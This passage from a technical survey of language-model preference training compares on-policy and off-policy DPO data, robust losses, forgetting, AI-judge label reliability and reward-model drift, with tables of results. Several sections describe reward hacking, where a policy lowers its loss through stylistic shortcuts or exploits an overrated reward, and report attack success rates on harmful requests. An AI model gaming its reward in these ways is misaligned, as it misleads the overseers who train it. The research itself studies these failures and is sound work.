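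The policy learned which direction to change its responses in and went far beyond either example. This is useful if going further keeps improving the responses, but it also shows the danger of a loss that depends only on the gap between two responses. Nothing in the pairs indicated that 81 sections were too many. If the comparisons had included the policy's own responses during training, a judge could have marked down those with too many sections.

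### Published recipes and their weak substitutes

Geng and colleagues next tested the hypothesis against the published training recipe for Tülu 3, a family of open models trained from Llama 3. Its preference data begin with 271,000 prompts and responses from strong models such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct. GPT-4o scores the responses, and the recipe pairs the highest-scoring one with one of the others. The scoring alone cost about $10,000. OLMo 2, another open model family, uses nearly the same procedure.

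The substitute recipe uses the same prompts and starting policy but needs no judge. A small model generates the chosen response, and the next smaller model in its family generates the rejected one. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Score of the model writing chosen responses | Tülu's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
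| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Various, mostly stronger models | 63.0 |

The best cheap dataset performed as well as the original. The approach also raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT's score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 using that model's original preference data. Labeling responses with GPT-4o instead of by model size changed Tülu's average only from 63.4 to 62.9. The two methods agreed 80.5% of the time, so model size predicted GPT-4o's labels fairly well.

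Qwen 2.5 3B was "weak" only in a qualified sense, since it was about as good as the starting Tülu model on average and better on seven of the 11 benchmarks. On MATH, a test of competition mathematics, it scored 63.1 and Tülu 31.2, so Tülu's improvement to 42.6 could come partly from a stronger teacher. IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, provides better evidence for the hypothesis, because Tülu rose from 71.3 to 78.6 although the Qwen model scored only 64.0. The gain from the 1.5B and 0.5B pair also supports the hypothesis, since the model writing the chosen responses was more than 11 points worse than Tülu on average.

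These results show that effective preference training doesn't require on-policy pairs. The main comparison had no version trained entirely on Tülu's own responses, so it can't establish that on-policy pairs would do worse. The closest experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of the 3B model, so only the chosen responses were on-policy at the start. Its average score rose by only 0.4 points, and reversing the pairs lowered it by 0.7, so the direction of the comparison mattered.

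### A proof with two weak teachers

Geng and colleagues prove that the effect can occur in logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. In their setup, a student model learns to prefer one teacher's labels over a weaker teacher's. Each model is represented by a direction in a high-dimensional space, and the closer that direction is to the true one, the more accurate the model is.

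Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles between the true direction and the student, the better teacher and the weaker teacher. A cosine of 1 means perfect agreement. Training moves the student along the difference between the teachers' directions, and this initially helps if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ · s > 0.

The first term is the useful signal. The quantity s measures how much the difference between the teachers points in the same direction as the student's existing error.

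Suppose the student has a cosine of 0.8 (about 80% accuracy) and the teachers have cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 (about 67% and 60%). The useful signal is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. If the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, s is zero and the student improves, even though both teachers are less accurate. If the better teacher makes exactly the student's kind of error and the weaker teacher's errors are unrelated to it, s is about 0.52, the left-hand side is about −0.34, and training makes the student worse.

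In a high-dimensional space, independent errors rarely line up, so most pairs of teachers work. Language models trained on similar text may have errors that line up more often than random directions do. The theorem also depends on stopping training at the right time, because the student can learn the teachers' errors if training runs too long.

### Quality and contrast

The Qwen 2.5 family has seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Geng and colleagues used all 21 pairs of sizes to build datasets with different levels of quality and contrast, then trained the same Tülu model on each. GPT-4o scored the quality of the responses from 1 to 5.

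Performance improved as the gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend. The quality of the chosen responses mattered less once it reached roughly the policy's own level. In the best case for each size, DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model gained more than supervised training on responses from the 72B model.

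Chosen responses from the 1.5B model worked less well than their gap predicted, so very poor responses still limit learning. At the other extreme, training Tülu to prefer 72B responses over 32B or 14B ones made it worse than before. The probability of both responses fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy was unlearning good behaviour. When a rejected response is better than anything the policy usually writes, lowering its probability is counterproductive. This is less of a risk when the policy writes both responses.

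Differences in contrast may help explain the first-round Zephyr results. Two samples from a weak policy can be similarly poor, which leaves little for the labeller to distinguish, while UltraFeedback more often pairs responses of clearly different quality. A developer can increase the contrast in on-policy data by sampling many responses and pairing the best with the worst. Li and Khashabi did this, but their on-policy DPO still performed about the same as off-policy DPO, so contrast is unlikely to be the only factor.

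### The cost of fresh responses

Using the same number of on-policy and off-policy training pairs doesn't equalize computation. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, each on-policy round required generating two new responses to each of about 60,000 prompts and labeling each pair, while the off-policy data already existed. Li and Khashabi acknowledge that on-policy DPO used more computation, and their method required the 27-billion-parameter reward model to score several responses per prompt.

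A developer might benefit as much from using the extra computation to filter existing pairs, fit a preference model for soft labels, or generate pairs with two small models. Using a single 3B model instead of the strong models to write the chosen responses cut the computation for generating data to about 6% of that in the original Tülu 3 recipe. But the developer must find models that differ in quality in a useful way, and the 72B experiments show that preferring a larger model's responses to a smaller one's isn't always enough.

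On-policy data most clearly justify the extra sampling when the policy already writes good responses, as Llama-3 did from the start and Zephyr did after one round of off-policy training. Weaker policies usually gained more from off-policy responses, which required no sampling. All of these models had at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the evaluations were chat benchmarks, which do not test whether mixing responses from different models makes a policy less safe.

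## Robustness to harmful requests, forgetting and changed preferences

Two preference datasets can leave a model with almost the same benchmark scores but very different answers to harmful requests. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They fine-tuned each model on 100,000 supervised examples, half of them about safety, and then ran three epochs of DPO on 10,000 pairs. The preference datasets all used the same prompts from SafeRLHF, a public collection of safety comparisons, but differed in where the responses came from and how the team chose the preferred one.

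To measure safety, the team gave each trained model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The attack success rate is the share of responses that scored 5. The last column below shows the average rate across all six models.

| How the team made the pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B | Six-model average |
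|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own responses, ranked by a reward model | 16% | 3% | 29% | 14.3% |
| Responses from 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 30% | 5% | 39% | 22.2% |
| Original SafeRLHF pairs with human labels | 27% | 25% | 41% | 25.7% |
| Responses from the six small models, ranked by a reward model | 26% | 17% | 40% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o's response over the policy's own | 56% | 52% | 66% | 53.8% |
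| A larger open model's response over the policy's own | 50% | 62% | 68% | 54.8% |
| Human-chosen response over the policy's own | 64% | 56% | 68% | 56.5% |

Pairs generated entirely by the policy gave the lowest rate for all six models, and results with a second set of prompts, from Anthropic's harmlessness data, supported the same conclusion. The policy generated these pairs once, before DPO began, so they were close to on-policy only at the start of training.

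The largest gaps in the table can't be attributed to the source of the responses alone, because nobody checked which response was safer in the last three rows. A fixed rule always marked the policy's response as rejected, even if it was a sensible refusal, and DPO then made that refusal less likely. Geng and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Tülu to prefer a 72B model's responses to those of a slightly smaller one.

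A fairer comparison uses the three datasets that a reward model ranked, where the averages are 14.3%, 22.2% and 28.3%. With 100 requests per model, some individual gaps are within sampling error, such as 27% against 30% for Qwen2-7B, so the agreement across all six models is stronger evidence than any single gap.

The ranking also depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues report a second measure, which counts an attack as successful if the response contains no standard refusal phrase. On this measure, the average attack success rate was 36% for the pool of 11 models and 54% for the policy's own responses. Phrase matching is crude, since a model can decline in other words, but the ranking is less certain because the two measures disagree on which of these datasets is safer.

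The study doesn't count refusals of harmless requests, so the safest models may also be the least helpful. The team ran its general benchmarks on separate models, trained on UltraFeedback prompts, so those results can't show whether this is the case. According to the abstract, mixing sources improved general performance, but each model's average score varied by only about two points across the training datasets. Scores on individual benchmarks varied more. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 50% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, when trained to prefer GPT-4o's responses, compared with 39% when trained on pairs of its own responses. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 37% and 43% respectively.

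### Pairs that are too easy to tell apart

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor safety results to reward hacking, in which a policy lowers its training loss through a shortcut instead of learning what makes a response safe. They trained a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted features, to distinguish chosen from rejected responses. It separated them almost perfectly when GPT-4o had written the chosen response and the policy had written the rejected one, but its scores overlapped when the policy had written both. The DPO loss also fell close to zero within a few steps on the GPT-4o pairs, but fell slowly on the policy's own pairs.

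The DPO formula makes such a shortcut plausible. Suppose both responses have 200 tokens and β = 0.1. If the policy makes each token of the chosen response about 13% more likely and each token of the rejected response about 12% less likely, the margin reaches 5. The gradient weight falls from 0.5 to less than 0.01, so the pair has almost no further effect. A policy could reach this margin by adopting GPT-4o's general style, without learning which requests to refuse. Two responses from the same policy are more alike in style, so their remaining differences are more likely to concern what the reward model was scoring.

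Across the models and datasets, attack success rates were lowest at moderate separability. They were higher for the hardest pairs, whose responses the classifier could barely distinguish, perhaps because those responses hardly differed in safety or the labels were inconsistent.

This is a correlation between datasets that also differ in other ways, and the team tried to find the shortcut but failed. They tried three corrections to the pairs that set human-chosen responses against the policy's own, which gave an attack success rate of 51%. Matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses gave 49%, removing stray formatting gave 60%, and keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores gave 53%. A stricter test would vary separability while keeping the source of the responses fixed. Without such a test, wrongly rejected refusals could explain much of the poor performance of the three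 unranked datasets, though they are less likely to explain the smaller gap between the policy's own pairs and the ranked pools.

### Forgetting after training on a new task

A model can also lose safe behaviour and other abilities when it is later trained on something else. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or solving Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a total. They then measured the average drop in accuracy on the other tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and two safety tests.

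In supervised training, the models imitated correct responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For reinforcement learning, the team used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with those of the others. An automatic check gave correct responses a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a negative drop is a small improvement.

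| Model and target task | Supervised gain | Supervised drop elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
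| Qwen-2.5-7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Supervised training improved instruction following more, but it caused a larger drop elsewhere in every row. With lower learning rates, the model forgot less but didn't reach the same accuracy on the target task, even with more epochs. Chat quality also fell. The Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval went from 41.6% to zero after supervised arithmetic training, but was 42.0% after GRPO. The zero may be partly because the model had started answering everything as if it were a number puzzle.

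This result is surprising because one might expect mode-seeking reinforcement learning (reverse KL) to erase old abilities faster than mode-covering supervised training (forward KL). Chen and colleagues simulated both with bell curves. When the policy was a single curve, it had to leave the old task to reach the new one, and reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting. When the policy had one curve for old knowledge and another for the new task, reverse KL moved the second curve and left the first almost unchanged, while forward KL took probability from the old curve to cover the new target. But reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new target was far enough away.

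Chen and colleagues conclude that the limited forgetting is mainly due to on-policy samples rather than the KL penalty. Removing the penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, usually learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little.

### How fresh the samples must be

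Training on the policy's own responses is not enough to prevent forgetting if they all come from the starting model. Chen and colleagues sampled responses from that model once, kept the correct ones and used them for supervised training. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained this way on general knowledge, it lost 34.6 points on the other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it imitated the 70B model and 0.3 with GRPO.

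In tests with two Qwen models, training on new responses generated at the start of each epoch caused little or no forgetting, and it matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary supervised training on the target task. Supervised training on responses saved from a GRPO run also caused less forgetting, even though the responses came from different stages of the policy's training. Approximately on-policy data therefore seems to be enough, as Tang and colleagues found when they slightly shuffled their online data.

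### Staying close to the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, attribute the same pattern to how far training moves the model from its starting point. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Because learning rates and other settings affect forgetting, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between new-task performance and forgetting. GRPO improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on earlier benchmarks, even without a KL penalty, while supervised training weakened earlier abilities as it improved performance on the new task.

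The simplest case is a prompt with two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. Suppose the starting policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Sampling from the policy and training only on correct answers moves the probabilities towards 0.86 for A and 0.14 for B, with a KL divergence of 0.36 nats from the starting policy. Supervised training on examples that always answer B also leads to perfect accuracy, but with a divergence of 2.3 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy gradient methods converge to the fully correct policy with the smallest divergence from the starting one. The proof assumes that the family of possible policies has a regular shape, which is generally not true of neural networks.

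Researchers tested whether divergence predicts forgetting in a small network trained to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and they measured how much of that ability it lost. KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whereas measures of how much the weights had changed explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

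The best predictor is the KL divergence averaged over the starting policy's responses, the opposite direction from the usual KL penalty. The usual direction did almost as well in the digit task, at 93%.

Methods other than on-policy sampling can also keep the divergence small. In the digit task, the team calculated the correct labels that required the least change from the starting model. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This fits the result of Liu and colleagues, who matched online training by controlling which offline data could influence the policy.

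Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so KL divergence explained about 27% of the variation in forgetting. After GRPO on arithmetic, Llama-3.2-1B had a divergence of 70.6 and lost nothing on other tasks. After supervised training on general knowledge, it had a lower divergence of 48.4 but lost 28.9 points. The same KL divergence evidently leads to different amounts of forgetting on different tasks, so it is more useful for comparing runs on one task than as a universal limit.

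### What this implies for preference pairs

Both studies mainly test reinforcement learning with task rewards, where a program or answer key can check success, and they mostly compare it with supervised imitation. Neither tests DPO on fresh pairs against DPO on old ones, so their evidence about preference pairs is indirect.

In the closest experiment, from *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions with SimPO, a contrastive loss similar to DPO, using correct and incorrect responses from external sources. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as supervised training. An on-policy method that imitated only correct responses, with no negative gradient, preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. So learning from rejected responses doesn't prevent forgetting by itself, even if it helps the model learn the new task.

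Ordinary preference training may still cause less forgetting than these experiments suggest. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate for DPO at least 20 times lower than any that Shenfeld and colleagues tried for SimPO, and most of the general benchmark scores in Wang and colleagues' study barely depended on the source of the responses. *CroCo* likewise found no catastrophic forgetting after DPO on another model's text. The case for using fresh pairs to protect against forgetting is therefore strongest when training changes the policy a lot.

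### Losses that allow for wrong labels and changed users

Robust versions of DPO protect against problems in parts of the data that on-policy sampling leaves alone. A preference example consists of a prompt, two responses and a label, and Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, write its probability as

P(prompt) × P(responses | prompt) × P(label | prompt, responses).

On-policy sampling changes the middle factor. Jian and Yang hold that factor fixed and let the other two vary, along with the proportions of different groups in the data. They use distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss under the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the training data.

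For labels, that distance is a number ρ, the largest share of labels that an imaginary adversary may flip. Let m be the DPO margin. A correct label gives a loss of −log σ(m), and a flipped one gives −log σ(−m), which equals −log σ(m) + m. Flipping is therefore harmful only when m is positive, in which case the adversary flips as many labels as possible. The worst-case loss is

−log σ(m) + ρ · max(m, 0).

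Ordinary DPO keeps increasing the margin m without limit, but for ρ below 0.5 this loss is lowest at m = log[(1 − ρ)/ρ], which is about 4.6 if ρ = 0.01 and 2.2 if ρ = 0.1. If ρ is 0.5 or more, the best margin is zero because the labels may carry no information.

The penalty limits how strongly the policy can favor the response labeled as preferred, but it doesn't identify wrong labels. If a label is wrong and the policy ranks the pair correctly, the margin is negative and the extra term is zero, so the update is the same as in standard DPO. The policy still learns the wrong preference, but the margin stops growing at a finite value.

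TPO handles changes in prompts by shifting each prompt's numerical representation in the direction that most increases the loss. It handles changes in groups by giving more weight to those with the highest loss. Jian and Yang tested it on short emotional texts with Qwen2.5-0.5B, changing the prompts, groups and preferences together. TPO ranked 85.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 82.6% for DPO. On the worst-served group, TPO's accuracy was 79.9% and DPO's was 76.4%. However, ranking accuracy can be a poor guide to what a policy writes.

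Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, focus on labels alone. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimated probability q that the first response wins and allows a larger error when q is close to one half. If the policy already favours the first response, the adversary lowers q to

q − √(ρq(1 − q)),

or to zero if the result would be negative. With ρ = 0.1, a probability of 0.80 becomes 0.67, while 0.99 becomes 0.96. A label of exactly 1 doesn't change at all, so a judge that is confidently wrong escapes the correction.

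DPO-PRO's results are mixed. The team trained a Phi-3-mini policy on UltraFeedback with randomly flipped preferences and measured the share of its responses that a reward model scored above the dataset's chosen ones. With 30% of preferences flipped, the best version of DPO-PRO scored 27.8%, slightly below standard DPO at 28.2%. With 60% flipped, its best version scored 24.1%, compared with 21.8% for DPO. Most labels are wrong at that level, so a method can do better simply by learning less from them.

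In a second task, designing reward functions for a public health programme, DPO-PRO scored 63.9% and DPO scored 45.0% when 30% of preferences were flipped. DPO-PRO scored only 35.3% without any flips, and such a large improvement from adding errors suggests that the measurements are noisy.

### Why fresh responses do not correct the labels or prompts

On-policy sampling corrects the mismatch between the data and the policy's current responses. Kim, Yun and colleagues analyse this advantage in their coverage theorem. But the labels still depend on whoever compares the new responses. Kim, Verma and colleagues argue that iterative DPO does not remove the uncertainty in these labels, because judges make mistakes and people disagree or change their minds.

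Extra labels can average out random errors, but not a judge's bias. If people prefer response A to response B 80% of the time and 20% of labels flip at random, A still wins 68% of comparisons, and more labels make that lead clearer. If a judge's bias makes B win 60% of the time, more labels only make the policy more confident in B.

Similarly, a developer who draws every prompt from software questions can sample new answers at each step without learning how the policy handles medical questions. Training on software questions may change the policy's medical answers too, and no comparison will show the change. Kim, Verma and colleagues suggest that iterative training reduces uncertainty about prompts as well as responses, but this is true only if the developer also collects new prompts.

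Fresh responses labelled by the same people don't correct an imbalance between groups of users either. Suppose that 80% of annotators always prefer A and 20% always prefer B. The average DPO loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.4 in favour of A, where the loss is 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. Minimising the loss of the worst-served group instead gives a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69 for both groups. That is fairer, but it leaves the policy with no preference between A and B. Satisfying both groups would require information about the user.

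Developers can combine the two approaches. Jian and Yang also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on on-policy pairs labelled by a reward model. With ρ = 0.005, TPO scored 79.6% on IFEval, compared with 75.4% for DPO, while scores on the other five benchmarks changed by 1.2 points or less. TPO still scored 77.6% without the label penalty, so about half of the gain came from the rest of the method. These benchmarks measure general ability, and the experiment didn't introduce label errors or change the users' preferences.

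## How reliable model-generated preference labels are

Researchers usually check a judge's labels against people's, but people often disagree with one another. In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) measured disagreement between the judge and people, and among people, for the dataset of the same name. That dataset first appeared in 2023 and supplied the off-policy responses in many of the experiments above. GPT-4 scored four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. To make the scores more consistent, the team asked it to rate instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, gave it written standards for each score, showed it all four responses together and required a reason for every score.

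Three students then compared 400 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback and three chat benchmarks. They could also declare a tie, so random choices would agree 33% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, slightly more often than the students agreed with each other (about 56%). It agreed with their majority vote, which averages out some individual noise, 68.6% of the time.

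GPT-4 could therefore substitute for one of these students about as well as another student could. But similar agreement rates can hide large errors on particular kinds of prompt. The team also compared how often each judge preferred its own model to an OpenAI model on the 266 benchmark pairs where at least two students agreed.

| Judge | AlpacaEval | Evol-Instruct | UltraChat | Average win rate |
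|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' majority | 78.5% | 68.1% | 46.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 | 83.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% | 67.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.1% | 59.6% | 73.5% | 76.1% |

GPT-4's average was within 3 points of the students', but its score was 11 points lower than theirs on one benchmark and 15 points higher on another. On reasoning tasks, it declared fewer ties and more losses for the team's model than the students did. When an expert worked out the correct answers, the results closely matched the students' judgements. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, so the agreement rates are a historical baseline and not an estimate for current models.

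Human labels can also reward the wrong thing, and a model judge that agreed perfectly with them would do the same. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to summarise on 60,000 human comparisons. Labellers preferred its summaries of online posts to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time. The model had learned to copy 71% of the sentences in those summaries straight from the posts. Copying kept the summaries accurate, as the instructions asked, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to verify accuracy.

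### Order, length and the judge's own kind of text

An order effect is an error that depends on which response the judge reads first. Cui and colleagues randomised the order in their benchmark tests, while Guo and colleagues queried their judge in both orders and averaged the results. Averaging is much safer for labelling a training pair. Suppose the better response leads by 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and the judge adds 1 to the score of whichever response comes first. The judge then picks the better response 82% of the time when it comes first but only 38% of the time when it comes second. Random ordering balances these errors over a dataset but leaves many individual labels wrong. Averaging the two probabilities gives 60%, close to the 62% for an unbiased judge. If the bias is a constant bonus, the average always favours the better response. Averaging takes two queries per label.

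The preference for longer answers is harder to correct because longer answers are sometimes better. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people judged about 10,500 comparisons. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, people preferred the longer one about 73% of the time. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these labels with DPO increased its average answer length from 310 to 378 tokens.

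Automated scores can show a similar pattern. Ferrara and colleagues scored the 8-billion-parameter policies with a small 2025–26 reward model, and the scores rose almost in step with length, from 4.9 for the shortest answers to 6.7 for the longest. This correlation could reflect a preference for length, real improvements in the longer answers, or both. The scores of the 0.5-billion-parameter policies did not follow length in the same way, so the relationship also depends on the policy.

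*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) also provides only indirect evidence that a judge prefers its own kind of text. It reports win rates from people and from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences by prompting commercial models. Each comparison was against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Win rate, simulated annotators | Win rate, people |
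|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| LLaMA-7B after supervised fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| LLaMA-7B before fine-tuning | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The simulated annotators rated the two commercial models 8 to 9 points higher than people did, and the fine-tuned open model about 8 points lower. This is consistent with a preference for text like their own, but they also overrated the untuned LLaMA model, and a preference for longer or more polished answers could produce much of the same pattern. The UltraFeedback test gives some evidence against a preference for similar text, because GPT-4 favoured a LLaMA-based model over OpenAI models slightly more often than the students did. However, the LLaMA-based model had been trained against a reward model fitted partly to GPT-4's scores, so it may have learned to produce text that GPT-4 rates highly. A better test would have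 several judges compare the same texts, matched for quality and length.

### Training on AI labels and on human labels

Agreement on individual labels matters less than what a policy learns from them. The AlpacaFarm results allow a rough comparison, because researchers ran the same PPO procedure with simulated preferences and with human ones. PPO raised the win rate over supervised fine-tuning by 10.1 points when simulated annotators provided the labels and evaluated the policy, and by 10.8 points when people did both. Each kind of feedback therefore produced about the same gain when judged by the kind of annotator that provided it. Because the evaluators differed, these results don't show that people would like the policy trained on simulated labels as much.

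Cui and colleagues tested GPT-4's UltraFeedback scores more directly by training a 13-billion-parameter reward model on them and checking its predictions against four datasets of human preferences. It was right 66.8% of the time on average. Adding three human preference datasets to the training data raised this to 71.0%, mostly by improving accuracy on test data from the same sources. On OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, for example, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 74.0%. On the one test set with no counterpart in the training data, it rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. The human labels evidently helped the reward model learn what particular groups of annotators wanted, but did little to help it predict the preferences of others.

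Labels from a narrow classifier can do much worse. Ziegler and colleagues trained one model to write cheerful story continuations using 5,000 human comparisons, and another using scores from a classifier of positive and negative product reviews. Labellers preferred the first model in 77% of cases. The classifier had learned what makes a review positive, which differs from what makes a story cheerful.

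In the study of online AI feedback, human raters preferred the policy trained on a judge's labels to one trained on human labels, but the labelled responses also differed. Overall, the evidence suggests that labels from a strong, broad judge can train a policy about as well as ordinary human labels on general chat tasks. The evidence is weaker for specialised groups of users and for reasoning tasks, where the judge may be wrong about the answer.

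### Why a fixed reward model loses accuracy

A fixed reward model can become less accurate as the policy trains, because the responses being compared change. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. From best to worst, people rank them B, C, A, but the reward model ranks them C, B, A, so it gets only the comparison between B and C wrong. The starting policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Training against the reward model changes these to 20%, 30% and 50%, so more of the comparisons are between B and C.

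| Pair | Reward model's ranking | Share of pairs from the starting policy | Share of pairs from the later policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Correct | 67% | 19% |
| A and C | Correct | 22% | 32% |
| B and C | Wrong | 11% | 48% |

Excluding pairs of identical responses, the reward model's accuracy falls from 89% to 52%, barely better than chance. It falls because optimisation moves probability towards the response that the reward model overrates.

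Ziegler and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2019 and tried to solve it by continuing to collect human labels on the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model during training. With the same total of 60,000 labels, people preferred the resulting news summaries to those from offline training 65% of the time. For summaries of online posts, the figure is 71% in the paper's introduction but 64% in its detailed results. Fresh labels made no difference on the simpler task of writing in a given style, where a few thousand comparisons were enough. The researchers warned that results varied considerably between runs, and that the online system was hard to debug and made poor labelling harder to notice. They recommended collecting labels in large batches instead, as iterative methods now do.

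Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, measured the loss of accuracy directly, using small OPT models on four artificial tasks with known rewards. One task was to fit as many words as possible from a list of 30 into a short response. A reward model trained on 50,000 comparisons usually became less accurate on the policy's responses as training continued. Its accuracy fell to about 50% at some points on the word task and a mathematics task.

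D2PO alternates between labels from the true reward function and labels from a reward model. At intervals, the true reward function labels a few of the policy's newest pairs, usually those about which the reward model is least certain. These labels update the reward model, which then labels many more pairs for DPO. The reward model's accuracy stayed well above chance and sometimes rose during training. Using 2,600 to 5,600 true labels, some of them collected during training, gave higher rewards than using 50,000 collected beforehand, so the timing of expensive labels can evidently matter more than their number.

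The benefit was less clear in realistic chat experiments with Llama-2-7B. D2PO raised the training reward faster than a method with a fixed reward model, but results on AlpacaEval 2.0 were inconsistent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the training reward and the benchmark judge reflect different preferences. If so, keeping the reward model accurate made the policy better by its labeller's standards, but the method cannot guarantee improvement by the standards of a different judge.

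### Reweighting old comparisons

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to correct the reward model with the old ones. They use importance weighting, a statistical method that makes data from one distribution stand in for data from another. The weight of a pair is

w = [π(y⁺|x) · π(y⁻|x)] / [π₁(y⁺|x) · π₁(y⁻|x)],

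where π is the current policy and π₁ is the starting policy that generated the comparisons. Training multiplies the reward model's loss on each pair by w.

In the example with three responses, A has become one third as likely, B is unchanged and C is five times as likely. Pairs of A and B therefore get a weight of 0.33, pairs of A and C a weight of 1.67, and pairs of B and C a weight of 5. These weights raise the share of comparisons between B and C from 11% to 48% of the total, which matches their share among the later policy's pairs. Training now pushes the reward model strongly to correct its ranking of B and C.

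Reweighting helps because a reward model has limited capacity and cannot fit every comparison equally well, not because it adds information about preferences. Ackermann and colleagues prove that ordinary training can produce the wrong reward model even with unlimited comparisons from the starting policy, because it finds the best fit for that policy's responses. A reward model that could represent human preferences exactly would not have this problem, since the same solution would be right for responses from both the starting policy and the policy being trained.

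The correction also adds noise. In the example, a few comparisons between B and C dominate the loss, and the weighted dataset is as informative as an unweighted one about 38% as large. The weights can be far more extreme for long responses. In the language experiments, the researchers therefore raise them to the power of 0.001, which makes them almost equal: a weight of 5 becomes 1.002, and a weight of one million becomes 1.014. They also limit the largest weights. Together, these changes make the correction much weaker than the theory describes.

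The method still performed well. On summarisation with Pythia-1B, PPO had an average win rate of 62.9% against reference summaries, as measured by a gold reward model. The method reached 73.6% after three stages of training, the second and third of which used a retrained reward model. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the figures were 80.5% and 89.6%. The gain on a chat task was smaller, from 66.1% to 69.5%.

| Training method, one run each | Win rate |
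|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the part of the network that predicts future reward | 60.0% |
| PPO, measuring drift from a more recent policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing the reference policy accounted for most of the improvement, with the reward model unchanged. A weaker KL penalty alone didn't match the full method. The reweighted reward model may add a few points, but single runs are limited evidence for such a small difference.

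Lang and colleagues also update the reward model without new human labels, using artificial ones instead. In one version of their method, they sample ten responses to a prompt and group those that mean the same thing. If one group is large enough, they choose a response from it as the winner and one from another group as the loser. This version had a win rate of 50.2% with simulated annotators, compared with 46.8% for PPO, and 57.4% with people, compared with 55.1% for PPO. When Ackermann and colleagues implemented this version for summarisation, it did worse than PPO with both models they tried.

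The weakness may be the assumption that the most common answer is the best one. This is reasonable when a question has one correct answer and the policy usually produces it. For open-ended requests, the most common answer may only reflect the policy's tendencies, and the artificial labels then train the reward model to give those tendencies higher scores.

### When the policy labels its own responses

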